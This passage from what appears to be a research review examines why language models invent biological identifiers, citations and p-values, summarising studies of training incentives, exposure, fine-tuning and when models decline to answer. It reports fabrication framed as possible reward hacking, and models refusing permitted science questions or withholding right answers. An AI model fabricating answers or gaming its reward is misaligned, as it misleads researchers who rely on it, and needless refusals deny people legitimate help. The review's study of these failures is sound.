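| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For all four models, the check prevented more wrong answers than right ones. Per 100 questions, it prevented 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones from GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check for all of them, because it reduced the number of right answers.

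Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in the prompt, and the check improved every model's score, even when wrong answers carried no penalty. A small gain in accuracy is unsurprising in the no-penalty case, because when the two answers disagreed, the procedure used a different prompt to pick the better one instead of declining to answer.

The experiment shows that accuracy scoring can discourage a useful fix, but it does not show that this is why today's models guess. Developers do not have to follow the incentive. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt stated no scoring rule, although guessing would have raised its accuracy. Its developer evidently accepted a lower accuracy score to get fewer wrong answers.

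In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the effect of incentives from that of missing knowledge. Naboulsi points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. Naboulsi compared base and post-trained versions of the same open models on 900 questions about legal cases, scientific papers and medical research. Some questions had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none. Naboulsi registered the predictions before running any model.

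Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. This is consistent with the theory that guessing begins in pretraining, because the theorem concerns statements that a base model generates in the same proportions as its training text. A base model given a question may continue with something other than an answer, which gives it less opportunity to invent a source. Post-training teaches it to answer, which exposes existing gaps in its knowledge.

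Asking for citations also sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but reduced it in the three base models among the first twelve versions tested, a gap of 48 percentage points. A base model added later fabricated more when asked for citations, which narrowed the gap to 41.5 points across fifteen versions. Part of the gap could come from asking for a longer answer. When Naboulsi compared the request for citations with a request for extra length alone, a difference of 28 points remained, or 13 points in the analysis as originally registered.

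These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. They also fit the simpler explanation that post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply citations when asked. Naboulsi made the more specific prediction that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but this failed both in the original twelve versions and after three more were added. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible cause but "not proven", and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

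The same experiment would work for database questions. Researchers could post-train several copies of one base model on gene–identifier questions, penalizing wrong answers by a different amount in each copy, and then test them on genes left out of the post-training. If the copies stored the same pairings but differed in how often they invented identifiers, the difference would come from the reward.

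## Whether exposure in training explains which answers are right

Training explains why a model guesses an identifier it has not stored, but models do get some arbitrary identifiers right. The most likely reason is exposure, since a model has more chances to store a term and its identifier if the training text often pairs them. The facts-seen-once theorem uses exposure to estimate an overall error rate, but it does not predict which answers will be right. To test whether exposure can predict this, some researchers compared models' right and wrong answers with how often each identifier appears in print, and others trained a model on chosen pairs and measured what it learned.

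### Which identifiers models get right

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the identifiers of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) and 4,023 terms in the part of the Gene Ontology (GO) that names places in the cell, such as the nucleus. They also counted how often each term and each identifier appears in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text papers, and how many annotations use each term. An annotation is a curator's database entry, such as one recording that a disease causes tremor.

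| | HPO | GO (places in the cell) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct identifiers | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, correct identifiers | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Average count of the term in papers | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average count of the identifier in papers | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Average annotations per term | 14.1 | 209.4 |
| Terms with no annotations | 40.4% | 54.4% |

HPO terms appear in papers nearly eight times as often as the GO terms, probably because many of them are ordinary medical words. But HPO identifiers appear only a ninth as often as GO identifiers, and the models got about half as many right. A model can see the word "tremor" thousands of times without learning its code if the code rarely appears nearby. The two catalogues differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

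The differences within each catalogue are more convincing. Among terms that no annotation uses, the models gave the right identifier for only 0.3% in HPO and 0.4% in GO. Their accuracy on terms with at least one annotation, inferred from the overall scores, was about 15% for HPO and between 36% and 39% for GO.

Hier and colleagues then tested nine possible predictors of a correct answer. Four measured use: the count of the term in papers, the count of the identifier in papers, the number of annotations, and whether there were any annotations. The other five were the term's length, the variety of digits in the identifier, whether the identifier starts with three zeros, the term's depth in the catalogue's hierarchy, and whether it has any narrower terms below it. They used all nine in a logistic regression, which estimated the probability that an answer was correct. For HPO, the best signs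 of a right answer were many annotations and leading zeros, and the best sign of a wrong one was having no annotations. For GO, the counts of identifiers and annotations mattered most. The term's length and place in the hierarchy added little.

The regression correctly predicted whether GPT-4o would give the right identifier for 95% of HPO terms, but predicting "wrong" for every term would have been correct for 91%. The regression also predicted "wrong" for more than half of the terms GPT-4o got right. It was much better at ranking terms. Given one term that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, it assigned the higher probability to the right one about 95% of the time. The predictors therefore show which terms a model is more likely to know, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether it will get a particular term right.

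A model can also score much higher when it chooses its own terms. In a test reported in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, GPT-4o looked at images of 27 patients and listed the signs it recognized, with their HPO identifiers. It gave 117 terms, and 50 of the identifiers (about 43%) were right. That is almost five times its accuracy on the whole catalogue, probably because it mostly named common signs. A user who asks only about common signs could therefore get a much better impression of the model than one who asks about rare ones.

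### What the leading zeros might mean

The effect of leading zeros is harder to explain. Both models did better on HPO identifiers that start with 000, such as HP:0001337 for tremor. About a third of HPO identifiers start this way.

Hier and colleagues suggest that tokenization may be the cause. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 split long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 0001337 becomes 000, 133 and 7. But tokenization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GO identifiers also have seven digits and are split into groups of the same sizes, yet the zeros made hardly any difference there.

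Age is another possible explanation. Catalogues tend to give out low numbers first, so identifiers that start with 000 are probably older and have had more time to spread through papers, data files and websites. Counts from papers would miss much of this spread, because the average HPO identifier appears in them only about once. If age is the reason, the zeros are another sign of exposure, and the right answers still come from stored pairs. But low GO numbers are probably older as well and show no effect, which also counts somewhat against this explanation.

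The zeros could also reflect a guessing habit. A model that has seen many HPO identifiers starting with 000 may start most of its guesses that way, and those guesses would always be wrong for the two thirds of the catalogue whose identifiers start differently. The habit alone cannot produce many right answers, because the model would still have to choose among 10,000 possible endings. It could help a model that has learned only part of an identifier, such as one that has linked a term to the last few digits but not to the first three.

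The models' wrong answers would help separate these explanations. If most wrong answers start with 000 even when the right identifier does not, the models habitually guess identifiers that start with 000. Comparing identifiers of the same age with and without the zeros would test whether age matters. Hier and colleagues report neither check.

### Well-studied genes and provisional ones

Genes show a similar pattern. NCBI gives many predicted genes a provisional symbol, "LOC" followed by a number, until they get an official one. Few papers mention these genes. Huang and colleagues found that the models were substantially more accurate on genes with ordinary symbols than on LOC genes in three of their multiple-choice tasks.

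Huang and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that models probably saw the well-studied genes more often in training, and that the symbols of those genes often contain hints that a LOC number lacks. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because LOC genes have both less literature and less informative symbols. A better test would compare genes that all have official symbols but appear in different numbers of papers.

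### Common medical terms with invented codes

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that exposure matters. The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of coded medical terms. In one part, the models received hospital discharge notes with marked phrases and had to give the code for each phrase.

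The models gave the expected code for 30% to 45% of the phrases. These scores depend on an answer key that the researchers built partly with their own company's software. Between 14% and 19% of the models' codes did not exist in the US edition of the catalogue. This figure is more reliable than the scores, because it only requires checking whether a code exists.

Born and colleagues also estimated how common each medical concept is by counting it in 100,000 discharge notes. Models were slightly more likely to invent codes for rare concepts, but the correlation was only −0.04. Frequency therefore accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in invented codes (the square of the correlation).

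This is weak evidence against exposure, because the researchers counted concepts in hospital notes. Doctors write "MCV" for the average volume of a red blood cell without adding its SNOMED code, and their notes are mostly private. A concept can therefore be very common in hospitals while its code is rare in training text. Most of the phrases that led to the most invented codes were blood test abbreviations such as MCV.

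GPT-5.2's mistakes on these phrases support the same explanation. It was told to use SNOMED but often gave codes from other catalogues, including LOINC, which laboratories widely use for their tests. For MCV it sometimes gave 787-2, which is a correct LOINC code. The model had apparently stored a code for this test, but from the catalogue people usually use for it. However, it also gave MCV the LOINC code for the maximum size of a tumor.

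The invented codes that Born and colleagues reported also differ from the wrong Ensembl identifiers that Forero found, most of which belonged to other genes. A SNOMED code ends in a check digit, which software calculates from the other digits to catch typing errors. Nearly all of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit, so the models very probably put together at least part of each code themselves instead of copying it whole from a database.

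### What the correlations leave open

None of these studies measured exposure directly. OpenAI and Meta have not published the training text of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so Hier and colleagues had to use papers and annotations as substitutes. Pericharla and colleagues cite a study by Bombieri and colleagues that used a different substitute, how often terms and identifiers appear together on the web, and also found a strong link with accuracy.

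Researchers can measure exposure directly in models whose training text is public. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an index of the complete training text of two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to count how often each entity appears and study how models judge popularity. Researchers could use the same index to count how often "tremor" appears near HP:0001337, and test whether OLMo's accuracy rises with such counts.

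Even exact counts of how often terms appear in the training data would not prove that exposure causes right answers. Commonly used terms tend to be older, and websites may present them in more varied ways. Either difference could help a model learn them.

Exposure might affect whether a model can recall a fact as well as whether it stores it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate storage from recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer and had it supply the missing fact. To test recall, they asked four questions about the fact without the passage, two in each direction. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time.

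By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without working through the problem first. For leading models, the share of facts stored differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, but the share recalled often differed by more than 25 points. The recall test is strict, since a model fails a fact if it misses one question in either direction. But both groups of facts faced the same test, so strictness alone does not explain why the models recalled so many fewer of the obscure ones.

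It is unclear whether this applies to identifiers. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training text, whereas many HPO identifiers hardly appear in prose. A similar storage test would also be hard to build. Ontology files usually list identifiers in numerical order, so a model given the preceding entries could often work out the next identifier without having stored it.

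### Training a model on chosen pairs

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide how often each fact appears. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment using facts about people and institutions, in which researchers trained models further on 4,000 sentences. One association appeared at a fixed low rate, and a competing one appeared between one and fourteen times as often. The total number of sentences about each person stayed the same. The more often the competing association appeared, the more the models preferred it. This shows that exposure can cause a preference, but the effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model.

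Pericharla and colleagues ran a similar experiment with biological identifiers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The model is much smaller than GPT-4o and could give almost none of the identifiers correctly before fine-tuning.

For each of HPO, GO and the HGNC gene catalogue, 600 pairs were chosen for training and another 600 were held out. Both sets ranged evenly from common identifiers to rare ones, but excluded those with no recorded use. The HGNC genes are particularly useful for comparison because each has both a symbol and an arbitrary number.

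They trained eight copies of the model, one for each combination of task and direction. Each training pair appeared in five wordings, and each copy went through its training set up to 20 times, so it could see a pair up to 100 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting only exact matches. The scores on unseen pairs are calculated from the published gains and losses.

| Task | GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | Llama, trained pairs: before | After | Llama, unseen pairs: before | After |
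|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to identifier | 8.8 | 0.5 | 21.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| HPO identifier to term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GO term to identifier | 33.3 | 1.0 | 43.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| GO identifier to term | 17.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 8.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| HGNC number to gene name | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gene name to symbol | 98.7 | 79.5 | 98.8 | 83.5 | 87.4 |
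| Gene symbol to name | 89.8 | 45.8 | 96.0 | 48.9 | 69.9 |

Fine-tuning lifted the small model above GPT-4o for HPO and GO identifiers on the trained pairs, but it had almost no effect on any arbitrary code on unseen pairs. The GO model learned 1.2% of the unseen identifiers and forgot 1.3%, so its performance on them fell slightly.

### How unseen pairs separate inference from memorization

Training on some gene symbols can help a model with symbols it has not seen, because many of them follow from the gene's name and the model can learn the rule. Memorizing 600 HPO codes does not help with any others, because the codes are arbitrary.

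The results fit this difference. On unseen genes, the model that gave names for symbols began answering 24.7% of the pairs correctly and stopped answering 3.7% correctly, a net gain of 21 percentage points. For the model that gave symbols for names, the figures were 8.2% and 4.3%, a net gain of about 4 points. Pericharla and colleagues report only the gains as generalization, so their figure for the second model is about twice its improvement in accuracy.

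The net gains cannot come from memorizing the training pairs, but some may not come from inference either. Many of these genes appeared in Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining data, and fine-tuning may have helped the model retrieve names it had already stored. Fine-tuning may also have taught it HGNC's style of writing names, which matters when only an exact match counts. A clearer test would use invented genes with names and symbols that follow HGNC's conventions, because a model could not have stored those pairs and would have to infer them.

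Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right symbol for 79.5% of the training genes and the right HGNC number for none. It could have done better on symbols because they contain hints, because it had seen them far more often, or both. The symbols appear in papers about 9,300 times on average, and the numbers about once.

Pericharla and colleagues looked for the hints inside the model by comparing the lists of 4,096 numbers it uses to represent each name, symbol or identifier. Gene names were more similar to their own symbols than to other genes' symbols, but terms were no more similar to their own arbitrary identifiers than to others. The difference for symbols was modest, and they treat it as only part of the explanation. Shared letters could account for some of the difference, since a name and its symbol often have tokens in common.

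The model saw all of the training pairs for a task equally often during fine-tuning, but it learned only some of them. The HPO identifiers that it learned appear in papers 2.5 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for those it failed to learn. For GO, the averages are 15.0 and 3.1. The most likely reason is that the model had already partly stored the more common pairs in pretraining, which made them easier to learn.

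### Why the direction of the question matters

Models were generally better at giving an identifier for a term than a term for an identifier. GPT-4o gave the right identifier for 33.3% of GO terms but the right term for only 17.0% of GO identifiers. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that this is because papers usually print the term first, so the model mostly learns to predict the identifier from the term. Other researchers have found a similar "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot give A when asked about B.

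Word order in pretraining may not be the full explanation. Pericharla and colleagues also fine-tuned models on questions that started with the identifier, and the one trained on HPO pairs still learned none of its 600. Identifiers may be harder to use as cues because the model represents many of them in almost the same way.

GeneTuring's conversion task starts from the Ensembl identifier, which is probably the harder direction, so GPT-4o may have stored more of the pairs than its 99% error rate suggests. The chatbots Forero tested did somewhat better in the other direction, but the genes and models also differed, so the effect of direction can't be isolated.

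### Pairs that a model already half knows

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested directly whether partly stored pairs are easier to learn. Before fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, they asked it for each identifier 50 times with random sampling. They counted a pair as latent knowledge if at least one of the 50 answers was right, even if the model's most probable answer was wrong.

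Lucky guesses should have had little effect on this measure. A model that picked 50 HPO identifiers at random for each term, from those in use, would include the right one for about 0.3% of terms, or two of the 800 in the study.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi then trained the model on those 800 HPO pairs and tested it after each of 20 passes. It had 22 pairs right at the start. It gave the right identifier in at least one of the 20 tests for 71.9% of the pairs. The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a pair it had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 passes for the others. Pairs with at least five right answers out of 50 took about one pass.

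Latent knowledge was a very good sign that the model would learn a pair, since the model learned 98.4% of the pairs that had it. But the model also learned 69.7% of the pairs without latent knowledge, so its absence was a poor sign of failure. These figures imply that only about 60 of the 800 pairs had latent knowledge, so most of the pairs the model learned, roughly 500, lacked it.

The researchers also calculated how latent knowledge affected the speed of learning, adjusting for how common each term and identifier was. At a typical point in training, the model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a pair in the next pass if it had latent knowledge of that pair. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of annotations (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the rate of learning by 2.4, and the same increase in the identifier's count in papers multiplied it by 1.4. How often the term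 appeared made no clear difference.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor. That ranking is doubtful, because the ratio of 2.7 for latent knowledge compares pairs that have it with pairs that do not, while the ratio of 2.4 for annotations is for one step on a scale. Two steps would multiply the rate by nearly six. The ratios also changed during training, so they are only averages. The safer conclusion is that latent knowledge and annotations each carried information that the other did not.

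In the same study, latent knowledge explained most of the rare gains on pairs that the model had not trained on. The researchers fine-tuned another copy on 400 GO pairs and tested it on 379 others that it initially got wrong. It got 22 of them (5.8%) right after at least one pass. At any given point, such a gain was about 14 times as likely for pairs with latent knowledge (plausible range 4 to 43). Gains were very rare among the 338 pairs without it. The model had probably stored the newly correct identifiers weakly in pretraining rather than inferred them, and fine-tuning happened to make the right one its most probable answer.

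Fifty samples will miss some weakly stored pairs. If the model gives the right identifier 1% of the time, the identifier has a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 samples. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model had perfect knowledge of an answer by an internal measure but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated samples. Some of the pairs without a correct sample may therefore also have been partly stored, which could be one reason the model learned so many of them.

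The share of pairs that models learn through fine-tuning varies greatly between studies. In a 2025 preprint, Pericharla and colleagues trained the same model on 200 pairs per catalogue, and it gained only 2.5% of the HPO pairs but 77% of the GO pairs. With 600 pairs, it gained 20.7% for HPO and 42.8% for GO. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's figure for HPO is higher, at 71.9%, partly because they counted a pair as learned even if the model later forgot it. Larger sets also mean more adjustments to the model over 20 passes (about 625 for 200 pairs and 2,500 for 800), and the GO samples covered different parts of the catalogue. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how learnable each catalogue is. The difference between trained and unseen arbitrary identifiers is much more consistent, since gains on unseen ones were small in all three studies.

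Fine-tuning also made the model lose some correct answers. Before fine-tuning, it answered 43 of the GO pairs in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study correctly, but it got 24 of those wrong after at least one later pass. Pairs in the training set were about 90% less likely to be lost at any given point than pairs outside it. Neither latent knowledge nor the frequency of the identifier clearly protected against this loss. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a list of identifiers would therefore need to include the ones it already gets right, or risk losing them.

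## Whether models decline when they should

A model that has not stored a record can still avoid a false answer by declining to answer. Models sometimes decline biological questions, but how often they do so varies with the kind of question and with whether the prompt explicitly allows it. Whether a model declines is a poor guide to whether it could have answered correctly.

### Refusing to align, agreeing to convert

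In the GeneTuring tests, Shang and colleagues found that models often responded that they could not do the alignment and species tasks, which both start from a fragment of DNA, but rarely did so when converting Ensembl identifiers to gene symbols. GPT-4o had almost no chance of success on either kind of task, yet its 99% error rate on the conversions means that it declined at most about 3 times in 300 attempts.

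One likely reason for the difference between tasks is that a model can learn to decline alignment questions as a general rule. No model without tools can search a genome, so declining is right for almost every DNA fragment, and a few post-training examples might teach the rule. No such rule works for identifiers, because a model may have stored the identifier of TP53 but not that of ANKS6, and the two questions look alike. To decline correctly, the model has to detect whether it has stored the identifier for each gene.

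Whether a model declines may also depend on how often text pairs that kind of query with an answer. Many tables list a gene symbol next to an Ensembl identifier, so a model is likely to continue an identifier with a symbol even when it has not learned the right one. Few documents print a fragment of DNA followed by the name of its chromosome, so a model may be less likely to continue a sequence with a chromosome name.

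GeneTuring's two programming tasks offer a partial check because they use the same kind of DNA fragments but require code to align them. Models rarely declined these tasks, so DNA in the prompt is not enough to cause a refusal. Some of the programs they wrote called functions that do not exist. However, a model can reasonably attempt an alignment program, and most prompts specified Python code with no explanation, which left little room to decline.

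### Invented p-values

Experiments often produce a list of genes, such as those unusually active in a tumor. To find out what the genes have in common, biologists usually run an enrichment analysis, which tests whether a function like DNA repair is more common in the list than chance would explain. The test gives each function a p-value, the probability that a random list of the same size would contain at least as many genes with that function.

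Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2023), in *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize 70 lists of human genes without statistical software. Some summaries included p-values that the researchers had not specifically requested, and the models also supplied p-values when asked for them. These p-values looked plausible, but the models had made them up.

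The formula shows how much information the models lacked. Suppose there are N genes in total, K of them have the function, and k of the n genes on the list have it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the p-value is:

p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed from i = k to n

If 3 of 15 listed genes have a particular function, the p-value is about 0.00005 when 100 of all 20,000 genes have that function and about 0.04 when 1,000 do. To get the p-value right, a model would need to know quite accurately how many genes have the function and then do the arithmetic without a mistake.

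The refusals in GeneTuring show that models sometimes decline requests that are beyond their abilities. Joachimiak and colleagues, however, conclude that a model hallucinates in this situation instead of saying that it can't do the task. The models they tested may have made up p-values partly because the form of the answer was again familiar, since papers usually print a p-value beside each enriched function. The prompt also included the instruction to "perform a term enrichment test", which calls for a p-value. The models' age may also matter, because all three are older than GPT-4o.

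### Random lists of genes

Models can do better when the instructions tell them how to decline. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) asked five models to name the main function of a list of genes and to rate their confidence from 0 to 1. They told the models to answer "system of unrelated proteins" if their confidence was zero. They used 100 real lists from the Gene Ontology, 100 versions with half the genes random, and 100 that were entirely random.

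GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the random lists and had at least medium confidence in its names for 96% of the real ones. The other four models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 70B) were often confident about random lists. In one example, GPT-4's confidence fell from 0.92 for the real list to 0.80 for the half-random one and 0 for the random one, while Llama 2's was 0.87 for all three.

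These ratings are not probabilities that an answer is right. They clustered so tightly that Hu and colleagues classed ratings from 0.01 to 0.81 as low confidence and those from 0.87 up as high.

GPT-4 was more cautious than standard enrichment analysis, which found a significant function for 27% of the random lists. Of 300 gene clusters from real experiments, GPT-4 named 135, while enrichment analysis named 229. But many of the names from both methods fitted their clusters poorly. Hu and colleagues compared each cluster with all the human genes associated with its name, and only 42 of GPT-4's names and 33 from enrichment analysis had an overlap of at least 10%. By that standard, GPT-4 did not produce fewer useful names by being more cautious.

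Declining to name a random gene list is probably easier than declining to convert an identifier. A model that knows what each gene does can tell from the prompt that the genes have little in common, but an Ensembl identifier doesn't indicate whether the model has stored the matching symbol.

### When the database field is empty

SciHorizon-Gene has 36,444 questions about empty fields in gene records, and the correct response to each is "no right answer". Huang and colleagues tested models on a sample of these questions about synonyms and chromosomes, and counted any other choice as a hallucination.

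Larger and newer models within a family tended to choose "no right answer" more often. Most models also did better on synonyms than on chromosomes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to synonyms being mainly a matter of wording.

Another explanation is that "no right answer" is more believable for synonyms, since many genes have only one name. But every human gene has a location, nearly always on a chromosome, so an empty location field means only that the database does not give it. A model can therefore be right to reject "no right answer" because the gene must be somewhere, although it is still guessing if it then picks a chromosome at random. Adding an option such as "location not recorded" would make the test fairer.

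An empty synonym field does not prove that there are no synonyms either, because a paper may use a name that the database has not recorded. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, used a stricter rule for questions based on research papers. They kept a wrong option only if the source paper contradicted it, since a claim the paper does not mention can still be true.

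Huang and colleagues' measure also does not distinguish a model that recognizes gaps from one that tends to choose "no right answer" regardless, because a model that always chose it would get a perfect score. The improvement with size and generation could therefore be partly general caution. GPT-4o's results would fit this explanation, since it resisted hallucination best among the leading models but was only moderately good at giving complete answers to questions with several correct ones.

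### Whether offering the option helps

LAB-Bench, the predecessor of Laurent and colleagues' LABBench2, includes an "Insufficient information" option in every multiple-choice question. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) gives scores for three models that answered its database questions without retrieved evidence. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from those scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
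|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 12.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 36.7% | 25.8% |

GPT-4o almost never declined GeneTuring's identifier conversions, and Claude 3.5 also hallucinated on many of them. On this benchmark, which lists a refusal among the answers, both models declined more than half of the questions. The difference is so large that the option probably makes models much more willing to decline, though it may not be the only cause, because the two benchmarks ask about different things.

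The models also declined database questions more often than questions about manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 24% of the sequence questions, and GPT-5.4 declined 15%. GeneTuring showed the reverse pattern, which makes sense because models can answer many of LAB-Bench's sequence questions from the prompt, whereas GeneTuring's alignment questions require a genome. Evidently, a sequence in the prompt does not generally make a model decline.

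GPT-5.4 declined far less often than the two older models. For every 100 database questions, it answered about 27 more than GPT-4o, of which about 17 were right and 10 were wrong. The additional right answers reflect better recall or better guessing.

In the same study, GPT-5.4 was given 91 open questions about details in biology papers, with no options to choose from and nothing to consult. It declined none of them and got 16 right.

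### Wrong answers from current models

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis that covers factual questions in several fields, including health and science. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalizes wrong answers but not declining. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

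The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the percentage of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a version without the questions that had become too easy. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 come from earlier 2026 leaderboards.

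| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of all that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave about a third as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5, mostly because it got more questions right. It declined only slightly more often. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining.

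Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right, and declined or partly answered the rest. A low rate is not always a sign of good judgment, though. The much smaller LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Some refusals result from safety policies rather than a lack of knowledge. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safety policies led that model to refuse many science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, it scored 93% when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, but 56% when the testers counted its refusals as failures. A current model might refuse to identify a piece of DNA for the same reason. Researchers who measure how often models decline therefore need to separate safety refusals from admissions of not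 knowing the answer.

### Right answers withheld

Declining loses a correct answer when the model would have been right. Wilcox and colleagues measured this with 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, a field that includes some ecology but no database lookups. Each question had four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In one version, one of the four answers was correct. In the other, the researchers replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Eight models answered both versions three times.

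The table covers six of the models. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from published averages and are approximate.

| Model | Right answer present: right | Wrong | Declined | Right answer removed: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 20% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 21% | 49% | 51% |
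| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |

When the right answer was present, Astra declined most of the questions but was right about nine times out of ten when it answered. Sol answered nearly every question, with 58% accuracy. If Astra could have matched that accuracy by answering every question, then by declining it withheld about 24 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 39 wrong ones.

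The models were much less sensitive to whether a right answer was available. Removing the right answer made the eight models decline only 5 percentage points more often on average. After correction for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra chose the right answer for about 34% of the questions when it was available, but declined only 11 percentage points more often when it was removed, so it must have chosen a wrong option in most of those cases.

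Many of these models therefore seem to have a general level of caution that changes little with the options they are given. However, this is not a pure test of ignorance, because a model might know the topic and still choose the closest option. Some of the refusals may also have been justified, because AI models wrote and checked the questions and no specialist reviewed them.

### Telling a model to answer only if it is sure

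Telling models to decline works inconsistently. DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday despite such an instruction. Models that could answer "NA" for invented microbes differed widely in how often they did. In Hu and colleagues' test, one set of instructions worked well for GPT-4 but poorly for the other models.

GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that a cautious model may lose little by declining. When GPT-5-mini was encouraged to guess, most of the extra answers it gave were wrong.

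None of these tests measured how an instruction to decline affects a model's answers about arbitrary identifiers. Researchers could ask the same Ensembl questions with and without the words "answer only if you are sure", and count the wrong answers prevented and the right ones lost. The test would need to include well-known genes, because a model that has stored hardly any of the identifiers has few right answers to lose. For example, if GPT-4o had declined all of GeneTuring's conversion questions, it would have withheld at most about one right answer per 100 questions and avoided 99 wrong ones.

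## Whether repeated answers and internal signals reveal a guess

Because models often answer when they should decline, a user without an answer key needs another way to tell whether an identifier or chromosome is correct. The user can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, or estimate the model's confidence from its token probabilities or by asking it. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a name. All of these methods can help, but a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly and with high confidence.

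### What agreement between answers shows

A model that picks one of the 24 human chromosomes at random, with equal probability, has a 1 in 576 chance of giving the same answer three times in a row. If a model names chromosome 17 for TP53 three times, its weights probably favor that answer.

When a model repeats the same answer about TP53, it doesn't have to know anything about that gene, because it may have a default answer for genes it knows nothing about. Suppose a model has stored the right chromosome for 10% of genes and always gives it when asked about them. How well agreement between repeated answers distinguishes knowledge from guessing then depends on how the model guesses for the other 90%.

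| How the model guesses | Guessed genes with three matching answers | Share of all matching sets that come from stored facts |
|---|---|---|
| Every chromosome equally often | 0.2% | 98% |
| Chromosome 1 half the time, the others equally often | 12.5% | 47% |

A tester can detect a model's default answer by comparing its answers about different genes. If a model answers "chromosome 1" for half of all genes, getting that answer three times for one gene is weak evidence that the model isn't guessing, and much weaker than getting a rarer answer, such as "chromosome 17", three times. GeneTuring's published responses include three answers per question for most models, so researchers could already make this comparison.

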